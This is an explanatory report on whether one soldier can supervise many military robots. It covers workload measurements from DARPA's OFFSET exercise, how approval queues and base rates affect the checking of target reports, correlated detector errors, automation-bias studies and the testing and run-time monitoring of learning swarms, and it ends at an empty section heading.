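During each shift, the commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used this data to estimate the commander's cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload, then added a value for visual workload and combined them into a score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

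The noise meter failed during every shift, so the team filled in missing readings with random values close to the recorded ones. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the score was an average from a model of a different task, supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. Directing a swarm in virtual reality depends heavily on sight, but this method could not detect when the commander had too much to look at. Stress also raises the heart rate, which probably made the physical workload look higher than it was. Because these errors could make the score too low or too high, it is more useful for comparing one moment with another than for measuring exactly how close the commander was to a limit.

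#### "Frequently", or 3% of the time?

The commander's workload was at or above the overload threshold of 60 in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. At five seconds per estimate, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. The paper's abstract is still accurate in saying that workload crossed the threshold "frequently", because those minutes were spread over eight of the twelve recorded shifts, mostly in short bursts.

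Overload was also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the commander had orders to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In those first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to about 5%.

Workload did not always rise with the number of robots. The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, while the phone network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 virtual vehicles. The highest share of overload in any shift, 9.5%, came on a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and the commander directed 26 virtual vehicles. Two hours earlier, with 80 virtual vehicles, the share had been under 1%. Some of this may be measurement noise, since the team had no speech data that day. But it fits the fan-out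 formula, in which the time each problem takes matters as much as the time between problems.

One of the commanders said "We were flying blind" about a period when position reports were arriving at least half a minute late. The score cannot fully measure this danger, because a commander without up-to-date information may be fairly relaxed and still send robots to the wrong place.

The two commanders also knew the system far better than a typical soldier would. Both had helped develop it, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions, but do not report how many objects the swarm found or missed. The study therefore shows that two experts could keep directing a large swarm, but not how well an ordinary soldier would do after a short course.

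#### Everyone else on the field

"A single human" in the title means one person giving the orders. The paper mentions several other jobs but does not give the total number of people who helped. Someone ran the dispatcher from another part of the command centre, safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and others laid out the vehicles and changed batteries. The scenario "neutralised" so many aircraft that a person had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. A team leader gave the commander information and instructions, and the experimenter passed on messages from the rest of the team, which may have reduced the commander's workload.

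The aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so changing batteries alone requires a crew. Keeping 80 aircraft in the air on 15-minute batteries would mean changing more than five batteries a minute.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles that another OFFSET team settled on over five large field experiments: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander followed the situation but didn't give the swarm direct orders. The operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and the health engineer monitored the network and dealt with individual robots. This division of labour looks more realistic for a military unit, because a commander who is busy freeing a stuck robot can't also keep track of the mission.

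#### What the missions left out

DARPA used square printed codes, similar to QR codes, to represent hostile fighters, bystanders, explosives and clues, so the robots did not have to recognise people or weapons. A robot's camera could read a code easily, and the system looked up its meaning in a table. Bluetooth signals represented attacks. The commander did not have to study a blurred image and decide whether someone in a doorway was a fighter, and the workload figures did not include the time needed to approve fire.

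The exercise also used hardly any live video. In earlier exercises, the team had found that poor images and limited bandwidth made video of little use outdoors, and that robots inside buildings lost contact altogether. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's work, and that a recognition system with more errors might too. The commander worked in a separate room, and the design assumed a fast, reliable connection to the robots. Enemy jamming would break that assumption, and the exercise had network problems even without jamming.

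### When to leave a swarm alone

A swarm can perform better if its operator waits before giving the next order, because the robots are still adjusting to one another after the previous one. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. The fan-out formula does not account for this benefit, because it treats time without attention only as something a robot can tolerate.

The four robots in the section on consensus were averaging their estimates of a flooded road's width. After five rounds they held 3.9, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.1 metres. If the operator then orders them to cross if the road is less than 7 metres wide, three robots set off and the fourth stays behind. If the operator waits another five rounds before giving the same order, all four estimates are below 7 and the whole group crosses together.

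The launches at Fort Campbell raised a similar problem. When many vehicles set off at once, they got in each other's way and then tried to find new routes by themselves. The commander usually gave them time to do so. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early with new orders, and the workload estimates rose into overload within the first five minutes. Adams and colleagues did not test whether waiting would have cleared the launch area sooner, so the example only illustrates the choice an operator faces.

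A swarm that is still settling can look exactly like one that is stuck, so an operator may waste time by waiting too long or undo the robots' progress by interfering too early. A display that showed whether the robots' estimates or positions were still converging would help. Neglect benevolence also limits the benefit of faster controls, because an operator who can give an order every two seconds gains little if the swarm needs thirty seconds to settle after each one.

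### How many soldiers armies have actually needed

Trials with larger ground vehicles had much lower ratios of robots to people than OFFSET. In July 2024 a US Army platoon used two control vehicles to direct four robotic combat vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions, as DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024) reports. The platoon found that it needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and communicate on several radio networks, and it had three for the same four robots when it went to the National Training Center in September. Soldiers controlled these robots remotely, so better self-driving software should improve the ratio. But the platoon also had to talk to its company commander, which takes time that the fan-out formula does not count.

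A study that the Army Research Laboratory released on 30 September 2026 is more encouraging. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation operating a formation of one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the kind the Army plans as a successor to its helicopters, and shared small drones. They faced human opponents in contested conditions. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

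A human opponent makes this a better test than a fixed script would. But stable workload doesn't mean that one soldier could have done the job of several, because 13 people shared the work. Two weeks of practice may also have made the later, harder missions feel easier. The soldiers also rated their own workload, and such ratings can be misleading. In the OFFSET study, the commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the estimates from sensors averaged 47. Another study from the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as problems that still need research.

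| Case | Who directed the robots | Robots | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, 16 November 2021 | 1 commander, with a support team | 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots, later with 30 virtual vehicles | Preset plays |
| OFFSET, last shift | 2 commanders, with a support team | 110 aircraft and 30 ground robots, later with virtual vehicles | Preset plays |
| US Army platoon, September 2024 | Soldiers in 3 control vehicles | 4 ground robots | Remote control |
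| Army Research Laboratory, 2026 | 13 soldiers | 2 ground robots, an aircraft and shared drones, all simulated | Mixed formation |

### One soldier and a wolf pack

One soldier could very probably command a pack of China's robot wolves, if commanding means giving the pack a mission. At least four wolves appeared in the mock street battle. One operator at Fort Knox sent out four vehicles, and an OFFSET commander launched many times that number with a few signals.

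It is much less certain that one soldier could keep the pack working once things went wrong. If each wolf could be left alone for 120 seconds and then needed 20 seconds of attention, as in the earlier example, one person could easily supervise four. If each needed 60 seconds of attention, the limit would be three. Legged robots on rubble, with walls blocking their radios, could easily need that much help. And if the soldier had to confirm every shot, as Chinese state media say a human does, two wolves reporting targets at the same moment would have to be handled one at a time, while the other two went unwatched.

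China has not published a neglect time or an interaction time for the wolves. The Army's platoon learned how many control vehicles it needed only by taking its robots on exercises, where two proved too few.

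## What is human approval worth when many robots report targets?

At Fort Knox, the software sent each detection to an operator as a cropped image, and no vehicle could fire until the operator approved. Okdiario reports that Jason Gregory of DARPA said the operator has full control over how to respond to what the robots see. But the operator can judge only what reaches the screen, and only in the time between one report and the next. Approval also prevents mistakes only if the operator disagrees with the software when it is wrong.

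### What a cropped image leaves out

In the earlier example, six robots found a truck under a tarpaulin in a disused factory. The operator would see a cropped image of the truck, perhaps with a label and a confidence score. The operator has to decide whether "military vehicle" is right before the label goes on a map that every unit can see.

| What the operator needs to know | Why a cropped image may not be enough |
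|---|---|
| What the object is | It has one angle, and enlarging a blurred picture adds no detail |
| How big it is | There may be nothing of known size beside it |
| Where it is | The robot's estimate of its own position may be wrong by a whole building |
| Who is near it | The crop cuts out people standing a few metres to the side |
| What it is doing | A still image has no movement |
| What has happened since | The picture may be minutes old when the operator opens it |
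| What else it could be | A single label leaves out the software's second guess |

The operators at Fort Knox saw the cropped images and also followed the vehicles' movements and communications from a control room. The published accounts don't describe what else, such as a map or a few seconds of video, was on the screen beside each image.

Intent is hard to judge from a picture. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Philip Root of DARPA described a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it is carrying explosives or children, and the van looks the same from outside either way. They put up a stop sign or send up a flare and watch how the driver responds, which a still image cannot show.

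### Thirty seconds a report

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to look at a report, check the map and decide. Twenty robots that each send six reports an hour produce 120 reports, which take the operator 60 minutes to review. That leaves no time to talk to a commander, help a stuck robot or check a report again. Ten robots reporting at the same rate produce 60 reports, which take 30 minutes.

A queue forms well before reports fill the operator's hour, because reports bunch together, just as requests for help do, and the operator can't save a quiet minute for later. Reports from 19 robots would therefore queue even though they leave the operator three minutes free. The table uses a standard queueing model in which reports arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds.

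| Robots | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait before the operator opens a report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With 19 robots, someone walking at five kilometres an hour would have gone almost 400 metres before the operator opened the picture. Real queues would probably be longer, because robots in the same street tend to see the same things at the same time.

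The easiest way for an operator to clear a queue of reports is to spend less time checking each one. If the operator of 20 robots spends 20 seconds on each report instead of 30, the average wait falls to 20 seconds. At ten seconds a report, the queue almost disappears. The operator sees the queue shrink at once, but the few additional wrong approvals may not be discovered for hours, if ever. An army that measures its operators by how quickly they respond will therefore encourage them to check less carefully.

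### A good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose the robots look at 1,000 vehicles in a town, ten of them military. Their detector reports 95% of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and mistakenly reports 5% of the civilian ones (its false-alarm rate).

On average, the detector reports 9.5 of the ten military vehicles and 49.5 of the 990 civilian ones, so only about 16% of its 59 reports are right. The detector is good, but civilian vehicles are so much more common that the small share it reports by mistake outnumbers the military vehicles it finds. If half the vehicles in town were military, the same detector would be right 95% of the time. An operator who learned to trust it on a training range full of mock tanks would be badly prepared for a town where nearly all the vehicles are civilian.

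These figures are illustrative because the Army has published no error rates for the Fort Knox software. An operator needs those rates, and a rough idea of how common real targets are, to judge how much to doubt a reported target. A 95% confidence score next to the image could easily mislead the operator.

### When three robots agree

Additional reports ought to help, and a swarm can supply many. If a robot reports 95% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones as targets, each independent report multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19. The odds start at 1 to 99. One report raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. A second raises the probability to about 78%, and a third to about 98.6%.

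This works only if the robots make their mistakes independently. If all three run the same software, a horse trailer with a pipe on top that fools one of them may fool them all. When their errors are identical, the second and third reports add no information, and the chance stays at 16%.

Real groups will fall in between, but even a little overlap in the robots' mistakes makes their agreement much less reliable. In the middle rows below, some civilian vehicles fool every robot, and the remaining mistakes are independent.

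| Share of each robot's false alarms that fool all three | Chance that three agreeing reports are right |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| One in ten | 63% |
| Half | 26% |
| Errors identical in every respect | 16% |

Several things can place a swarm near the bottom of this table. An army will usually load the same model onto every robot because that is cheaper to test and maintain. Federated learning has the same effect, since it is designed to give every robot one shared model. Even detectors from different companies may have learned from the same public images and have the same gaps. The robots may also tell one another what they have found before they report it, so a second report might not come from a second observation.

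The best evidence for this comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of these models from eight families, each with shared training data and architecture. Correctness correlated at 0.67 between models in the same family and at 0.53 between models in different families. By the paper's measure, the 17 models were statistically equivalent to only about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right 79% of the time, but a weighted vote of all 17 was never right because related models outvoted the best one.

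Statisticians often estimate the number of independent opinions in a group as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With Bugaud's figure of 0.67 for related models, three robots count as 1.3 independent ones and twenty count as 1.5. Adding more robots can never raise the result above 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for language models that judge other models' answers.

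Text-only models also tend to make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that when models estimate quantities, errors correlate at 0.906 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

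Robots have an advantage over these models, which all received identical questions, because they can view an object from different positions. One robot may see the horse trailer's hitch when another, on the opposite side, can't. Errors may therefore correlate less between robots than between models, though nobody has published the correlation for a ground robot swarm. An army could easily measure it on a range. Until one does, a screen showing "confirmed by three robots" is likely to make an operator more confident than the evidence justifies.

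### Do people reject wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Estimates of its strength differ between experiments, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether people had a real chance to check.

The most relevant recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), had fairly encouraging results. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

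In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while hearing this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference between the groups, but they can't prove it. The cadets had also done much better in practice rounds, although the estimates adjust for that.

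According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who didn't switch answers and, judging by the number of trials, that seems to include people who were already right. The task was also much easier than judging reports from a swarm, because each person handled ten pictures, with no queue and nothing else to do.

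People did far worse when they could not check the robot's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

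The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures. But it does share one feature with the cropped image. Once the picture reappeared without its mark, participants could not find the answer by looking longer, so the robot's opinion was the only new information they had.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong machine suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

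*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. Soldiers do have a stake, and in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted its moral understanding. But advice can easily change people's answers while they believe they are thinking for themselves, so the participants' decisions are better evidence than their written comments.

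Tiredness makes self-assessment even less reliable. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 active-duty US military personnel awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the seabed. Software circled possible threats, some wrongly, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. Their accuracy held up through the night, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Operators who must report how sure they are, as these do in their real job, may therefore mislead commanders most at the end of a long shift.

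An operator who let through 8.3% of the 50 or so false reports in the example town, the cadets' rate, would put about four wrong labels on the map. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering difficult questions adopted wrong AI suggestions 61% of the time. At that rate, about 30 wrong labels would get through, alongside at most nine or ten right ones. Neither rate comes from people supervising robots, but the gap between them shows how little we can tell about the number of wrong labels on the map just from knowing that a human approved them.

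### The Patriot cases of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the first case, the system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal asking it to identify itself. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. People approved this launch, but the symbol on the screen was wrong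 and they had little means of checking it.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once. The example town has a similar imbalance, with more delivery vans than military trucks.

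People can also die when operators distrust a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues recall that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Training operators to reject more of what the system shows them would have helped in one of these disasters but made the other more likely.

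### What might make approval more reliable

Raising the detector's threshold would give the operator more time for each report. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% but also lowers sensitivity to 80%. The robots then report 13 of the 1,000 vehicles instead of 59, and about 62% of those reports are correct. Checking them takes six and a half minutes instead of half an hour. But the robots miss an average of two of the ten military vehicles in each search, up from one every two searches, and nobody reviews the vehicles that the software doesn't report.

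There is decent evidence that too many false alarms do harm. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated drones in which operators responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often gave false alarms. But a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people accept more wrong advice from consistently accurate systems than from systems whose accuracy varies. So a better detector makes fewer mistakes, but operators are less likely to catch each one.

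**Fuller context** would fill some of the gaps in the first table. In DARPA's earlier Squad X programme, an operator could click on a map to see the motion the robot had detected, a still image and the suspected weapon, according to C4ISRNET's *Knock, knock. Who's there?* This is more useful than a crop alone, but as Root described it, everything on the screen supported the robot's identification of a threat. A good display would also include evidence against it, such as a second possible label or a robot that looked at the same object and reported nothing. The extra material takes time to read, and if each report takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, ten robots take up the operator's whole hour.

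Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the software's advice appears. That can't be enough by itself, because their participants committed to an answer before hearing from the robot and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Splitting up the question looks more promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a problem without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance. An operator could first answer "Is anyone standing near it?" and "Are there any markings?" before seeing the software's label. The order of reports may need similar care. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes fingerprint examiners who spent longer on whichever print was at the top of a computer's list, even after researchers had shuffled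 the list.

**A second reviewer** helps if the two people judge independently. If each wrongly approves 20% of false reports and both must approve, only 4% get through. If the second simply follows the first, 20% still get through. Requiring two approvals also doubles the staff time and blocks more correct reports. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of those, the pair rejects 19%. None of the experiments above tested a second reviewer on reports from robots, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests that agreement can reinforce a mistake. Quiz teams failed to take correct AI advice 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. The second reviewer should therefore answer before seeing the first person's decision or the software's label.

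**Time limits** can set a minimum viewing time or a deadline for deciding. A minimum stops an operator from approving ten reports in ten seconds, but it can't make the operator think, and it lengthens the queue. A deadline prevents decisions on old pictures, provided that an unopened report expires as a refusal. No experiment here compared different limits, so the better-supported step is to limit the load, for example by assigning each operator only as many robots as take up half of their time. Some friction in the controls may also help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that frictionless interfaces, and organisations that treat AI as authoritative, signal to people that oversight is unnecessary.

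**Records of refusals** are easy to keep and would reveal a great deal. In the example town, a careful operator should refuse about 84% of reports. If the log shows 5%, either the detector is far better than anyone thought or the operator is approving by habit. The refusal rate alone can't show which, and even a rate of 84% wouldn't prove that the operator was careful, because someone refusing reports at random could reach it too. Smith and colleagues used a more precise measure, calculating the share of wrong cues that an operator accepted and the share of correct cues that the operator rejected.

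That measure requires knowing the right answers, which an army seldom does during an operation. In exercises, it could mix in test images with known answers and compare operators' performance early and late in a shift. If an operator accepts more false targets late in the shift, that is a reason to relieve them, even if they feel just as confident.

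## Can a swarm that learns be predicted, tested and stopped?

An operator who rejects a report, or orders the robots out of a street, relies on them to behave as expected afterwards. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, distinguishes between wanting military AI to do what people expect and wanting it to do so for reasons they can follow. Learning makes those reasons much harder to follow. After a thousand test runs, engineers may know that a trained team of search robots gets stuck in 2% of buildings without knowing what those buildings have in common, so they can't tell whether the robots will get stuck in the next one.

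### Four robots and one door

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from how robots react to one another and that nobody programmed into any single robot. Suppose four unarmed search robots are each programmed to drive towards a destination and stay at least a metre from every other robot. Two are heading out of a room through its only door, and the other two are heading in. The first robot from each side reaches the doorway, and both stop a metre apart. The other two have closed up behind them, so the front robots can't back away and none of the four gets through.

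Researchers call this deadlock. In *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), two robots close to exactly their safety distance and then stop. With three robots, either every pair ends up at that distance or exactly two of the three pairs do, according to *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019). The safety rule works in each case, but avoiding collisions doesn't generally guarantee that vehicles arrive, as *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) notes. The same work describes the banker's algorithm, which lets a robot move only if enough room remains for every other robot to finish its journey eventually. This could prevent deadlock, but something has to track where every robot is and where it is going, which is difficult with patchy radio.

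All four robots work and follow their rules, and each would pass a test on its own. A mechanic could fix a robot that stopped in the doorway because its motor burned out, but to fix this problem the designers have to change the rules, for example by giving priority to robots that are leaving. They will probably discover the problem only if they test the robots together.

Unforeseen behaviour can also be welcome. In a wide corridor, the same two rules might sort the robots into two lanes, because each robot steers around oncoming traffic. Designers can also foresee a fault and accept it. For example, they may know about the doorway problem and expect an operator to nudge one robot back. After an accident, investigators therefore have to establish separately whether the group did something wrong and whether the designers could have foreseen it.

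Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found specialists divided over whether emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable. Some thought people could predict simple group behaviours, though not the details. No general method seemed to exist for working out a group's behaviour from its members' rules. Learned rules make this even harder because the designers didn't write them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expected militaries to limit swarms strictly until someone could verify their emergent behaviour in the conditions where they would be used. Nobody has yet published evidence of such verification for a large group of ground robots.

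### Why rare failures need so many trials

Ten robots have 45 possible radio links between them. If each link either works or doesn't, there are about 35 trillion patterns of working links. A simulator that tried one pattern per second would need more than a million years, even if the terrain, the weather and the number of working robots never changed. Most patterns would show nothing new, so testers try a sample. But a sample can easily miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of events, such as a relay robot breaking down while a second robot is in a stairwell and a third is turning round.

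Even a failure that needs no special combination may be too rare to turn up in a test. The "rule of three" shows how much a run of successes proves. If every trial has the same chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

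- n is the number of trials, none of which failed.
- p is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.
- The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A swarm that failed in one mission out of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The table assumes that a unit can run ten field trials a day.

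| Claim to support | Clean trials needed | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 10% of missions | 30 | 3 |
| Fewer than 1% | 300 | 30 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Fewer than 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000, or more than eight years |

If one trial fails, the testers would need about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support the claim of "below 1%". Ukraine reported more than 25,000 ground-robot missions in August 2026, and at that pace a 1% failure rate would mean more than 250 failures a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, since a supply robot stuck in a ditch is a nuisance but a wrong engagement may kill someone.

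Counting trials that aren't independent can also make the bound on the failure rate too low. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports that a swarm of eight small quadrotors avoided all collisions in outdoor tests of a collision check. The data came from 140 flights by individual drones. If all 140 counted as clean, independent trials, the bound would be about 2%. But drones flying together share wind, software and radio traffic, so a problem that affects one may affect all of them. The drones flew as a group of eight only six times, and six clean trials give a bound of 39%. The rule of three gives 50%, but it is accurate only for small failure rates. The researchers also used the data to improve the system during testing, so the early and late flights tested slightly different versions.

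The experiment is still unusually thorough for its field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 swarm papers from four conferences over five years and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% flew more than three drones outdoors.

### Retesting after the robots learn

The bound applies only to the software version and the mix of conditions that were tested. If 30 of the 300 clean trials took place at night, the bound for night missions is 3/30, or 10%. There is no bound for snow if the testers never saw any. In war, an opponent also creates situations that are not a random sample of what happens on a test range.

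Changing the software has the same effect. If the robots install a retrained model overnight, the new version has had no trials. The old results are still some guide if the update was small, but a small change to the numbers inside a neural network can greatly change what a robot does. Testers also have to recheck old skills, because retraining can erase them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

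Retraining RACER's software for new terrain takes a day, according to DARPA. Running 300 field trials takes a month at ten trials a day. An army that updated its vehicles every week would therefore replace each version before it had finished testing it, unless it did most of its testing in simulation.

If robots share model updates in the field and some messages don't get through, the group may run a mixture of old and new software. There are 1,022 ways to mix two versions among ten robots. Testers may have tried both versions thoroughly but none of the mixtures. Robots that learned to anticipate one another may then anticipate wrongly.

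The simplest safeguard is to freeze the software during a mission. The robots collect data, engineers retrain the model at base, and every robot gets the same tested version before it goes out again. The test results then still apply to the software in use, but a group that finds a better way through wet clay can't use it until the next day. A compromise is to let each robot adjust one or two settings, such as its speed on wet ground, within a range the engineers have already tested.

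### What each kind of check can guarantee

Engineers can gain confidence in ways other than repeating missions. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) compares formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and argues for using them together because each has different gaps. The table also lists limits that apply during the mission.

| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
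|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A low failure rate over a very large number of simulated runs, including ones too dangerous to stage | Cases outside the sample, and anything the simulator gets wrong about mud, sensors or radio |
| Field trials | Good performance on real ground with real radios | Rare failures, because trials are slow and costly and safety rules exclude some scenarios |
| Formal verification | Proof that a property holds in every state of a mathematical model | Whether the real robots match the model |
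| Run-time limits | One quantity, such as distance or area, stays within bounds whatever the learned software proposes | Whether the robots finish the task, and what happens if the sensors or messages behind the limit are wrong |

**Formal verification** can address rare failures because a proof covers every case in the model, but it becomes harder as the swarm grows. In model checking, a common form, a computer goes through every state that the model can reach. If each robot can be in 100 states, three robots have a million combinations and ten have a one followed by 20 zeros. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites work in which models close to the real control software could be checked only for fewer than four robots. Those models also left out physical dynamics, such as how long a robot takes to brake, which can produce the unforeseen behaviour that testers are looking for.

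*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) deals with the size problem by modelling the swarm as a whole, then comparing the results with rough simulations, detailed simulations and real robots. If these levels disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the engineers know where to look. This is probably the best available approach, although agreement is weaker evidence if all the levels share a false assumption, for example that neighbouring robots can always receive each other's signals. The evidence for military systems is less developed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several projects, and lists only preliminary evidence from particular scenarios for CoHoMa, the one in a defence setting. Guaranteeing key behaviours in the field is still an open problem for that project.

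**Run-time limits** don't require anyone to predict every move. The US Air Force asked for a flight plan for each drone when it tested its Perdix swarm of 103 small drones, but nobody could supply one because the drones chose their own paths. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, planners had to ask for a "box" of airspace instead. Knowing that the robots will stay inside the box is enough for many purposes, but it may not be enough on the ground, where the box could contain a school.

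Phillips and colleagues used a moving version of the box. At least several times a minute, each drone calculates a block of space containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for error in its satellite positioning. It broadcasts the block, and any drone whose block overlaps it takes evasive action. Each check takes about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting.

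For example, two search robots in a corridor are 20 metres apart and driving towards each other at about 2 metres per second. Either could be going as fast as 2.5, and either position could be wrong by a metre. In four seconds the first could reach the 11-metre mark and the second could reach the 9-metre mark, so the blocks overlap and the check raises an alarm. At their actual speeds, the robots would still be four metres apart. The method gives some false alarms like this so that it misses fewer real collisions. Calculating the blocks more precisely reduces the false alarms. In one of the drone examples, two blocks overlapped after a thousandth of a second of computing but not after a twentieth of a second.

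The check depends on messages, so a block that never arrives can't trigger an alarm, and the drones discard blocks that arrive too late to be useful. In an alley, every alarm may also lead to a stop, which brings back the problem of the doorway.

Limits on each robot can also miss a problem with the group. If each of ten robots may block one exit of a market for a minute, all ten exits could be blocked at once without any robot breaking its limit. A monitor therefore has to check the group as a whole, even when reports are missing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) compared two monitors for reconnaissance swarms under message loss and jamming. An ordinary central monitor several times gave a false all-clear without warning that data was missing, while the new design never did. If three robots report that their rooms are empty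 and seven send no report, the operator's screen should show the other seven rooms as unknown.

No combination of these methods removes every surprise. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises one study's argument that autonomous systems will inevitably have failures that nobody can anticipate individually. If that is right, somebody has to keep monitoring the system after it enters service.

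### What the Pentagon's own projects report

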